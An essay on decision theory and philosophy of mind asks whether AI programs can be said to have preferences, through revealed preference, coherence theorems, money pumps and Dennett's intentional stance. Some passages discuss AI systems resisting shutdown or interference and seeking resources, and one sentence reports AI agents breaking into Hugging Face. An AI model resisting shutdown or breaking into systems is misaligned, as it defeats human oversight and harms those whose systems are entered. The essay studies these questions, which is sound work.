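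A consistency test with high power against random choice can still miss inconsistent people if real choices cluster in one place. Andreoni and colleagues point out that budget lines may cross far from the bundles people actually buy. Random choosers would then often pick bundles near the crossing and fail the test, while inconsistent people would rarely pick bundles there.

Averaging can hide randomness. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that if consumers choose at random from what they can afford, they still buy less of a good on average when its price rises. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a short proof for two goods. Let each consumer spend a random fraction of income I on the first good, with an average fraction of m. Average purchases of that good are then mI divided by its price, which is what a utility maximizer who always spent the fraction m on it would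 buy. With I = 10 and m = ½, the averages are (2.5, 5) at prices (2, 1) and (5, 2.5) at prices (1, 2). Each average bundle would cost 12.5 at the other prices, which is more than the income of 10, so the averages satisfy GARP, although individual consumers may not. Anyone testing a program that behaves randomly should therefore check the separate runs, since the averages could pass even if the program has no stable preferences.

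These tests suit programs in one respect, because a program can answer far more questions than a person. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes giving AI systems many artificial budgets and measuring how far their choices depart from consistency. Because GARP is necessary and sufficient for utility maximization, a system that passes will also pass every other test of utility maximization on the same data. Andrews adds that a consistent system could still have a terrible objective.

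### Utilities from gambles

Purchases reveal at most how an agent ranks bundles of goods. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how choices between gambles can also reveal the gaps between utilities. They assumed that the agent knows the probabilities and that its preferences satisfy the four axioms that Bowling and colleagues later applied to histories: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. They proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function gives the preferred gamble in every pair the higher expected utility.

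To measure the function for the corridor, an observer sets the utility of square 1 to 0 and that of square 5 to 1. The observer then offers the agent a choice between square 3 for certain and a gamble that leads to square 5 with probability p and otherwise to square 1. The value of p at which the agent is indifferent is the utility of square 3. An agent that values square *n* at *n* is indifferent at p = ½, and one that values it at *n*² is indifferent at p = ⅓. After measuring the utilities of squares 2 and 4 in the same way, the observer can predict the agent's choice between any two gambles over the five squares. Afriat's theorem does not allow comparable predictions from a few purchases.

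Only the first two values were arbitrary, so *n* and 2*n* + 7 lead to the same choices. In *Utility and rational decision-making*, Wahde (2007) states the general result that if u represents the preferences, every other utility function that represents them has the form αu + β, with α positive.

Each of the axioms can be disputed. People may be unable to rank options that differ in many ways, which violates completeness. Wahde's example against continuity has three outcomes: winning $2, winning $1 and being killed. Continuity requires people to prefer a gamble between $2 and death to a certain $1, as long as the risk of death is small enough. That seems absurd, although people accept a small risk of death when they drive to save time.

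Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem drops the assumption that the agent knows the probabilities. The agent ranks *acts*, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, we can derive from it a probability for each event and a utility function, such that the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility. To find out which of two events an agent considers more likely, we can offer the same prize for each and see which bet it chooses. For example, a robot might choose between getting a full battery if the charger is on square 2 and getting one if the charger is on square 5. If it chooses the first, it treats square 2 as the more probable location.

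Savage's theorem offers a way around the objection that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, but it assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state. Someone who bets on rain may expect rain, or may need money more when it rains. The theorem also requires a ranking of every conceivable act, which nobody can observe. Andrews describes a counterpart for finite data that Echenique and Saito proved in 2015. It plays the same role as GARP, but for purchases of securities that each pay out in one state of the world.

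### Representing an agent and describing what it has

A program that always spends half its budget on each of two goods satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) at any prices, because its purchases maximize the product of the two quantities. Yet the program never compares two bundles. A more powerful test of consistency couldn't detect this, because the program's choices are consistent.

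Wahde gives the example of Stentor, a single-celled organism that attaches itself to a rock and sweeps food into its mouth. If it meets a harmful substance, it may turn away, reverse the motion of its cilia, contract, or let go of the rock. In one model, feeding has a constant utility, and each escape response has a utility that builds up with exposure and fades afterwards. Choosing the behavior with the highest utility at each moment reproduces what Stentor does quite accurately, including how it sometimes skips some of the escape responses. Stentor has no nervous system. The utilities may correspond to chemical processes in the cell, but the model's accuracy alone doesn't establish that.

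Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, distinguish two uses of theorems like Savage's: to say what an agent's degrees of belief and utilities are, and to justify the rules that beliefs should obey the laws of probability and agents should maximize expected utility. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have rarely separated measuring belief and desire from justifying such rules. Meacham and Weisberg reject the first use and argue that the usual form of the second therefore fails too. They think the theorem misidentifies the mental states people already have, and that defining "utility" as whatever number the theorem returns would make the claim true by definition but uninteresting.

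In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda made the gap precise with a rival representation of the same preferences. An agent that maximizes expected utility with probabilities P can also be described as having degrees of belief B = 9P + 1, which run from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. These don't obey the laws of probability, because heads and tails get 5.5 each, a total of 11, while "heads or tails" gets 10. On this description, the agent maximizes the sum of (B − 1) × utility over the possible outcomes. This sum is always nine times the expected utility, so the ranking of gambles is the same. If square *n* has utility *n*, for example, a coin toss between squares 1 and 5 scores 4.5 × 1 + 4.5 × 5 = 27, and square 3 for certain scores 9 × 3 = 27, so the agent is indifferent between them on either description.

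The same construction works on utilities. Suppose one program values square *n* at *n* and maximizes the ordinary weighted average. A second program values it at 2ⁿ and maximizes the weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the values after raising each to the power of its probability. For the coin toss between squares 1 and 5, the second program computes √(2 × 32) = 8, which is also its value for square 3. The two programs rank all gambles the same way, although 2ⁿ is not of the form α*n* + β. The uniqueness theorem therefore applies only if the observer assumes that the agent takes ordinary averages.

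Zynda concluded that the theorems cannot by themselves show that an agent really has the probabilities they assign to it. Someone who believes in such probabilities needs another reason to prefer the standard representation, such as its simplicity or its fit with other evidence. Alternatively, what is real about an agent might be only what all its equivalent representations have in common, just as a room has the same temperature whether we write it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. *Realism and representations in decision theory* compares numerical, scalar and structural realism, and develops the structural kind in most detail.

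The rival representations are not a problem for those who take utility to be a summary of choice. For Thoma, who defends treating preference as a matter of behavior, there is no further fact that could make one representation right and the other wrong. Both summarize the same choices, so economists can use whichever is more convenient. Economists often defend utility theory in a related way, saying that people choose *as if* they maximized utility, without consciously doing so. But the theory still has to predict better than its rivals, and Moscati and Tubaro (2009), in *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, examine experiments that compare it with Becker's model of random choosers.

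Treating utility as a summary works well for predicting the choices of a system that stays the same, but less well for an engineer who intends to change the system. An observer could not tell the two programs apart by their choices between gambles. Suppose somebody then adds 1 to the stored value of square 3 in each. The first program now values squares 3 and 4 at 4 each, while the second values them at 9 and 16 and still prefers square 4.

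## Whether avoiding losses forces a program to have a utility function

The coherence argument gives a reason to expect that a capable program's choices will fit a utility function, whereas a consistency test can only show whether they do. A program with inconsistent preferences will sometimes needlessly lose things it values, and a capable program presumably won't. If the argument works, we can know before anyone builds an advanced AI system that it will act as if it had a utility function.

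### From avoiding waste to expected utility

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that self-improving AI systems converge on an architecture from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. They do so whatever their initial design, because improving themselves means removing irrational habits that waste resources. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived expected utility from axioms, and Omohundro claimed to derive it from the absence of such habits.

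Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, put the argument in terms of *dominated strategies*. A strategy is dominated if another does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky's example is a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. He can spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three lives, or $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one. If he pays for the transplant but not the machine, he could have saved more lives with less money.

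If we ignore purchases too large to fit the budget neatly, either some price per life fits all of Robert's choices, or he could save more lives with the same money. The price need not exist anywhere in his head. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and sees none in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work, defines a coherence theorem as a proof that an agent must be consistent in some way or else suffer some penalty. With that term, the argument is short:

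1. According to certain coherence theorems, an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility maximization is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they maximized expected utility.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales traces this argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky and calls it surprisingly simple, given how hard it is to predict anything about such systems. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that humans might be unable to spot the remaining failures in a machine much more intelligent than they are.

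### Paying to go in circles

The best-known penalty for inconsistency is a *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 choosing among three contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige outweighs a $500 difference in salary, but prefers C to A because C pays $1,000 more.

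The academic starts with A and pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap it for C. The academic then pays another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The academic now has A again but has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

An academic who knew all the offers in advance would escape by stopping at C. They would realize that if they accepted B, they would then pay to return to A and end up with A and less money, and they prefer C to that.

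Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. Suppose the dean begins by asking for $20 to end the negotiation and leave the academic with A. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B for free, and if they refuse that too, the dean offers C for free. The academic knows that they would take C over A at the last offer, and therefore B over C at the offer before it, so refusing to pay leads to B. If they prefer A to B by more than $20, they will pay the $20 to keep A, even though they could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers. In a longer version of the negotiation, they pay more than $1 million.

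This reasoning relies on what Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*, the principle that what an agent may reasonably choose depends only on what it can still reach, not on what it has already turned down. An academic who stuck to a plan to refuse every offer would keep A without paying, but at the last offer they would have to turn down C even though they prefer it to A. Gustafsson argues that such resolute planning does not avoid the problem. Whether or not he is right, an agent with cyclic preferences that faces these offers must either lose money or act against one of its preferences.

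### What the theorems prove

Having a utility function requires much more than having preferences without cycles, so the argument needs theorems that establish the other requirements. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the usual candidates in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and concluded that none proves the first premise.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
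| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | Any connection between breaking the axioms and losing something |
| Dutch book arguments | A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, or who revises them by the wrong rule | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences, and any loss |
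| Complete class | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all of them positive | An argument that preferences are complete and transitive |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that avoiding losses forces a program to have a utility function. Suppose a robot cannot tell whether the charger is on square 2 or square 5. Driving to either square has a utility of 1 if the charger is there and 0 otherwise. Waiting for a technician has a utility of 0.4 wherever the charger is. Tossing a coin to decide where to drive has an expected utility of 0.5 in both cases, so it dominates waiting. No probabilities make waiting the best choice either, because driving to the more likely square has an expected utility of at least 0.5. If waiting had a utility of 0.6, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for a robot that gave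 each square a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

The proof turns each policy into a list of utilities, one for each circumstance, and then uses geometry to find the probabilities. But an agent's preferences can be represented by these utilities only if they are complete and transitive. Because the proof assumes complete preferences, the theorem cannot show that an agent needs them to avoid dominated strategies.

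It also matters that the probabilities are all positive. A robot that is certain the charger isn't on square 2 sees no benefit in a policy that would do better only if the charger were there. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (Shuo Li, 2026) describes a stranger failure, which Li proved with Jingni Yang. Savage's axioms allow a lottery over all the whole numbers in which each number has probability zero, although some number is certain to come up. Suppose one ticket has a utility of 0 whatever happens, and another has a utility of 1/*n* if the number *n* comes up. The second ticket is better whatever the number. Yet its expected utility is below 1/1,000, because the numbers up to 1,000 have a total probability of zero, and the same reasoning puts it below any other positive amount. Its expected utility is therefore 0, and the agent is indifferent between the tickets.

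Li adds that a bookmaker could exploit such an agent. An agent can therefore maximize expected utility in Savage's sense and still make dominated choices. This problem affects the general theory more than the robot, because the robot can distinguish only finitely many circumstances and can give each a positive probability.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between X and Y in two ways, and that we can distinguish them by adding a small bonus to one option. He is replying to the argument that preferences are automatically complete because an agent offered X and Y has to choose something. On that argument, an agent that always takes X prefers X, and an agent that sometimes takes X and sometimes Y is indifferent.

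Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an eleventh dollar. But a person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent it, because if neither the egg nor the album has the higher utility, their utilities are equal, and the extra dollar would make the person prefer the egg.

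An agent with such a gap seems open to exploitation. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. It first chooses between keeping A and giving it up for a choice between A− and B. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it might give up A. It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it might then take A−. It would end up with A− when it could have kept A, even though it knew all the options from the start.

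However, the agent's preferences never force it to take A−. Once it has given up A, it can avoid the loss by choosing B, since it doesn't prefer A− to B. Thornley generalizes this into a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy can have preferential gaps without ever falling for a money pump that exploits them.

The resolute academic had to act against their own preferences. Thornley proves that an agent following the policy never has to, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X and then faces a choice between Y and Z. It would not have turned down X if both were worse than X, so the policy permits at least one of them, say Z. The policy would make the agent act against its preferences only if it ruled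 out Y and the agent preferred Y to Z. But then Y would be worse than X and Z worse than Y, so Z would be worse than X, which contradicts the assumption that the policy permits Z.

The agent needs a memory, because its choice between A− and B depends on its earlier choices. In a single run, it may look like an agent with complete preferences. For example, if it gives up A and then takes B over A−, its choices fit the ranking B, A, A−, from best to worst. To find the gap in its preferences, an observer would have to compare runs and check whether the agent still sometimes takes the album when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

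Thornley also points out that Omohundro's derivation goes wrong because Omohundro treats an absence of cycles as transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C has no cycle, yet it violates transitivity, which requires it to prefer A to C.

### Whether the objection succeeds

According to Gustafsson, money-pump arguments show that rationality requires completeness, transitivity and independence, and they come close to showing that it requires continuity. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so whether they succeed also depends on the case of the egg and the album.

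That case depends in turn on decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still within reach matter. If the principle holds, having once turned down A is irrelevant, and A− is as reasonable a choice as B. Thornley's policy violates this principle, but the agent with the gap gives up much less than the academic, who had to pass up a contract they preferred. The agent only chooses between two options when it has no preference between them.

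The two philosophers also address different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks what advanced AI systems will do. Even if rationality requires separability, a developer can give a program a memory and a rule about options it has turned down.

In the discussion under *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic offered to supply the missing proof. Whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, the critic would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, and the agent would have no reason to object. Thornley answered that the agent would object if the swap left it with something worse than an option it had already turned down. The critic then asked for a concrete example of a powerful system that avoids dominated strategies without being a utility maximizer, and said that a rock avoids them only because it has no preferences.

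Another participant proposed an agent that prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if it has at least as many of each fruit and more of one. This agent may refuse to trade an apple for a banana or a banana for an apple, but it would accept a banana and $10,000 for an apple. If it also follows Thornley's policy, there is no obvious way to exploit it. A different reader found completeness quite reasonable and wanted to see a highly intelligent, economically useful system without it. The fruit trader is not such a system, but it does show that an agent with incomplete preferences can be described consistently.

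Others replied by looking for new money pumps. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. It will pay a dollar to go from C to B and another to go from B to A, then accept a dollar to go back to C, losing a dollar overall. Thornley conceded that this pump rules out one way of violating transitivity. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between A and C, an exploiter might let it choose C over A, then charge it a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A. But an agent that foresees these trades knows that choosing C will leave it with A minus two cents, so it chooses A.

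One participant objected that Thornley had merely replaced an assumption about preferences with assumptions about foresight and memory, and that an agent with one gap in its preferences hardly differs from a utility maximizer. Thornley agreed on both points but noted that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that one with many may behave quite differently.

Thornley also accepts that a powerful system built without much understanding might well resemble a utility maximizer, but he denies that the threat of exploitation would later turn other systems into utility maximizers. He has a practical interest in this because he hopes developers can use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

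The first premise is true only if we add the condition that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. If such an agent also follows no dominated strategy, its choices fit expected utility maximization. Thornley accepts this version as a fair reading of the complete class theorem, but it assumes most of what the original premise was meant to establish.

### Coherence without goals

Shah's objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* would hold even if Thornley were wrong about completeness. Any policy maximizes some utility function over histories, so proving that a system maximizes a utility function does not rule out any behavior.

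An agent also has to prefer some things to others before anyone can exploit it. Program C, which shuttles between squares 2 and 3, uses up battery charge with every move. This would be a money pump only if C preferred keeping the charge to moving, and nothing in its code compares the two. Shah similarly says that it makes little sense to talk of exploiting a robot that constantly twitches, because it is hard to attribute any preferences to it.

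In a later comment, Shah suggested thinking of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Five numbers, one for each square of the corridor, can replace a list of the robot's choices among infinitely many gambles, but the theorem allows any five numbers. A dangerous AI system would presumably be just as dangerous in a world without chance, where the theorem requires little beyond transitivity. Shah infers that the danger depends on which outcomes a system ranks highly, which the theorem doesn't determine.

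Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky didn't make. On Kosoy's reading, coherence arguments assume that an agent has goals and conclude that expected utility is the right way to model the agent. This fits Omohundro's later paper on AI drives, which defines an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them. Shah accepts the conditional claim but thinks many readers came away believing that the theorems also show that an agent has goals.

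Kosoy's reading also makes the arguments much weaker as a test of whether a program has preferences, because they assume that it does. Kosoy concedes that calling an agent an expected utility maximizer is vacuous without further restrictions, and takes this as a reason to look for better mathematical assumptions.

The two still disagree about whether an AI system could plan well without having goals of its own. Shah's example is Google Maps, which finds routes that people want and leaves the driving to them. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works within a model of the world that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would build its own model and discover that resources and survival help with almost any plan. Kosoy added that if people blindly carry out plans they don't understand, it makes little difference that the machine doesn't carry them out itself.

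### Pressure toward coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker conclusion that doesn't depend on a theorem. She agrees that no behavior is incompatible with coherence, but argues that coherence could still make some behavior more likely, because a system can have internal conflicts even if an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior.

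Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for no more than the $5 membership offered. The program might have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it has separate preferences for membership, better membership and money, and weighs them differently in different comparisons, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

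Grace compares the difference to that between two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the conversation, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the couple that disagrees will probably decide and drive off.

According to Grace, pressure toward coherence can come from the system itself, from its makers or whatever process selects it, and from competition with more coherent systems. She expects a system that yields to this pressure to become a less conflicted version of itself. A system that would trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is much less likely to develop a desire for one particular sequence of trades. Since it wastes less, it will pursue its goals more effectively, just as a company does better under one chief executive than under three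 who keep reversing one another's decisions.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure cannot be overwhelming. She also grants that coherence arguments may not apply to a system without anything like preferences, although its makers could have similar reasons to change it.

Ngo had already sided broadly with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), although he later lost confidence in the two definitions of coherence he used there. He objected that Grace's argument depends on internal preferences that she never properly defines. She tries to define them in a footnote, but again does so in terms of behavior, suggesting that something inside a system counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favor some outcomes over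 others in a range of circumstances.

The objection doesn't refute Grace's account of the gym program, where we can suppose that the code contains separate weights. But her argument gives us no way to tell whether a system whose workings nobody understands is like the contented couple or the couple that disagrees. We would have to find the system's preferences before we could say whether they conflict.

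### What training adds

The argument resumed in 2026, when a critic commenting on Shah's post held that Shah had missed how coherence arguments work in practice. Shah's construction can count an agent that pays to trade in circles as coherent by giving it a preference for histories that contain circular trades. But the critic said that reinforcement learning usually grades a system on the outcomes it achieves, so strategies that go in circles score poorly and training would eliminate any such preference. The critic's example was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

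Another participant answered that this concedes Shah's point. To conclude that a highly capable system will seek resources and resist interference, we need to know that it cares about outcomes. A system might instead want to avoid all planning and act at random from moment to moment, and getting better at satisfying that desire wouldn't make it seek power. Training on outcomes is a good reason to expect a system to care about them, but it is an additional premise that doesn't follow from coherence. This participant strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but no theorem guarantees it, so developers could aim for something else.

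The second participant is right about the logic. The critic's argument may well be the better guide to what companies will build, but it depends on what developers reward and how training on those rewards shapes the program. Developers can also grade a program's actions directly, although this is often harder. For example, a trading program's daily profit is easy to measure, but a court may take years to decide whether its trades were legal.

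Suppose a developer grades the corridor programs by outcomes, giving 1 point for each step that ends on square 5 and deducting 0.1 for each move. Over ten steps from square 1, program A earns 7 − 0.4 = 6.6 points. Program C moves on every step and never reaches square 5, so it earns −1. Training that favors higher scores will eliminate C, whatever utility function over histories C maximizes. But if the charger stays on square 5 throughout training, program B, which goes to the charger, also earns 6.6 points, so the scores do not distinguish it from A.

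## The intentional stance as a test for preferences

Coherence arguments apply to a program only if it already has preferences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed testing whether it does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and checking whether the resulting predictions come true. He called this the *intentional stance*, the name McGregor and colleagues later used for their work on teleo-environments.

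### One chess computer, three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a human opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. From the *physical stance*, the opponent would use the laws of physics to trace each keystroke through the circuits until the computer printed its reply. This would work in principle, but it involves far too many variables. People mostly take the physical stance when something has gone wrong, such as when they predict that an unplugged computer won't respond.

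From the *design stance*, the opponent ignores the circuits and assumes that the machine works as its designers intended. Someone who has the program can predict the machine's move by following the program's instructions. This prediction fails if a part breaks.

Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict in this way. But the opponent could still take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move from the rules, the position and the goal of checkmate, and expecting the computer to make it. This method relies on the program playing well, so it fails when the program blunders. It rarely identifies a single move, but it narrows the choice. Dennett later estimated that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

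### From beliefs and desires to a prediction

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

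Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation. For example, a man may believe there is a snake on the barstool because he seems to see one there. To attribute desires to people, an observer starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds whatever people believe to be a means to these. The observer first assumes perfect rationality, then lowers the estimate as mistakes turn up. When a prediction fails, we usually revise our view of what the system knows or how it weighs its goals before we doubt that it is rational.

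Suppose program B controls a robot in a corridor of 50 squares, with the robot on square 40 and the charger on square 31. An observer who knows that the robot runs on a battery and has a sensor for chargers would attribute to it a desire to reach the charger and a belief that the charger is on square 31. The observer would therefore predict that the robot will move left. If it moved right, the observer would check the sensor before dropping the assumption that the robot wants to reach the charger.

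The word "ought" makes this procedure stricter than fitting a utility function to a record of past behavior. The observer has to derive the goal from the system's situation and purpose, so the prediction can turn out wrong. Alexander's blue-minimizing robot fails this test because it never shoots the projector.

### The lectern and the thermostat

In 1971, Dennett left open whether chess computers really have beliefs and desires, claiming only that people can predict the machines by attributing such states to them. *True Believers* makes the much stronger claim that anything whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. Such a system's beliefs are those included in the interpretation that best predicts its behavior. On this view, a program prefers X to Y if that interpretation includes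 the preference.

Dennett saw that this test might count everything as having beliefs and desires. The lectern in his lecture hall could be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett answers that the stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. If somebody pushed it a meter to the left, we could say it now believed the center had moved, but only after seeing that it didn't go back.

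The thermostat is a harder case, because the stance does predict when it will turn off the boiler. We might say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. But the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it makes its states about heat in particular. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, and enough geography to infer that it is probably in a cold place if it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs and we could interpret its states in fewer ways, until in practice only one interpretation is left.

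Dennett finds no point in this series where real beliefs begin. The thermostat's minimal beliefs differ from our very rich ones only in degree. His test therefore excludes the lectern but counts the thermostat as having, to a very small degree, what people have.

### Martians and real patterns

Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with this objection. Suppose Martians knew enough physics to predict everything we do from the movements of particles. They wouldn't need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. If having beliefs depends on how useful the stance is, we would seem to have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

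Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern, however accurate their predictions were. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But they would not see that countless other movements, even by a different person, would have had the same effect on the market.

Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who listen as Mrs. Gardner answers the phone. Her husband says he will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating every event on the route, including the braking at an intersection that prevents a crash. The human's success without these calculations would look like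 magic to the Martian.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains what makes such a pattern real. Dennett used pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are the wrong color, a sender can instead give the rule and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any of the 900 dots, so the list takes about 90 bits. With enough wrong dots, this method is no shorter than sending every dot. According to Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described in fewer bits than it takes to send it bit by bit, whether or not anyone finds that description.

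His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by one simple rule about their neighbors. People have proved that a pattern of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so a pattern of perhaps ten trillion cells could play chess. Anyone could predict it perfectly by applying the rule to every cell over hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who recognized the chess player could instead work out White's best move and predict that. This prediction would sometimes be wrong, but it would take far less work.

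"Goes to the charger" is a compressed description of program B's moves. It stays the same length in any corridor, while a list of B's moves for every combination of robot and charger positions has 25 entries in a corridor of 5 squares and 10,000 in a corridor of 100. But "shuttles between squares 2 and 3" compresses program C's moves just as well without mentioning a goal. A short description therefore shows that the moves follow a pattern, but it doesn't show that the pattern is a preference. To show a preference, a description with a goal would have to do better than descriptions without one. Later researchers have tried to quantify this comparison.

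### Davidson, Lewis and the limits on interpretation

Dennett says little about how to decide what a system ought to believe and want. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis proposed more explicit constraints.

Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to understand a stranger's language from scratch. If the stranger points at the sky and speaks, the words may mean "it's raining", but only if the stranger believes that it is. The interpreter knows neither the meaning nor the belief, and needs each to work out the other. Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*, by which the interpreter assumes that the stranger's beliefs mostly fit together and are mostly true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls these two parts of the principle coherence and correspondence. Davidson also held that only creatures in communication with others can think, as *The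 Relevance of Radical Interpretation* recounts. On that view, a silent corridor robot would have no beliefs or desires, however well the intentional stance predicted its behavior.

Lewis (1974) gave his interpreter far more information, including every physical fact about a man called Karl, his history, and how he would have behaved in other circumstances. The interpreter has to use this information to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Under Lewis's *rationalization principle*, the beliefs and desires should make Karl's behavior rational, which for Lewis means that it maximizes his expected utility. Under his version of charity, Karl should believe and want what we would in his place. This version tolerates more error than Davidson's, because someone who had heard only false rumors would reasonably believe them.

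Rationalization alone excludes nothing, since any behavior maximizes some utility function. We need charity to rule out the strange ones, such as a desire to make exactly the movements Karl makes. This works for Karl because we know roughly what people want, but it is much less clear what we would want if we were a robot in a corridor. In a postscript, Lewis (1983) conceded that he had framed the problem too individualistically, and considered Karl together with others of his kind. A program's kind might be copies of the same code or all programs that do the same job, and the choice could change which preferences we attribute to it.

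These views all belong to *interpretationism*, which ties having beliefs and desires to being interpretable as having them. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) adopt William Child's distinction between *pure* interpretationists, who hold that being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having it, and *supplemented* interpretationists, who add a further condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read Dennett as requiring that attributing beliefs and desires to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does.

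The choice between pure and supplemented interpretationism affects simple programs most. A pure interpretationist could say that program A wants to reach square 5, because that desire predicts all its moves in the original corridor. A supplemented interpretationist could deny this, because "moves right until square 5" explains A's moves at least as well. The supplement makes the test more selective, but it fits awkwardly with the gradual series of thermostats in *True Believers*, where even the simplest has a minimal degree of belief.

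### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that behaves like a person but does no reasoning. A huge team of programmers writes down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always responds sensibly. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each turn, it searches again using the whole conversation so far. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply.

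Block uses the example to argue against the idea that intelligence is a capacity to respond sensibly, but it is also a problem for Dennett's account, because we could predict the machine well by attributing Aunt Bertha's opinions and tastes to it. On a smaller scale, a table with 25 entries could produce all of program B's moves in the original corridor without containing any rule about chargers.

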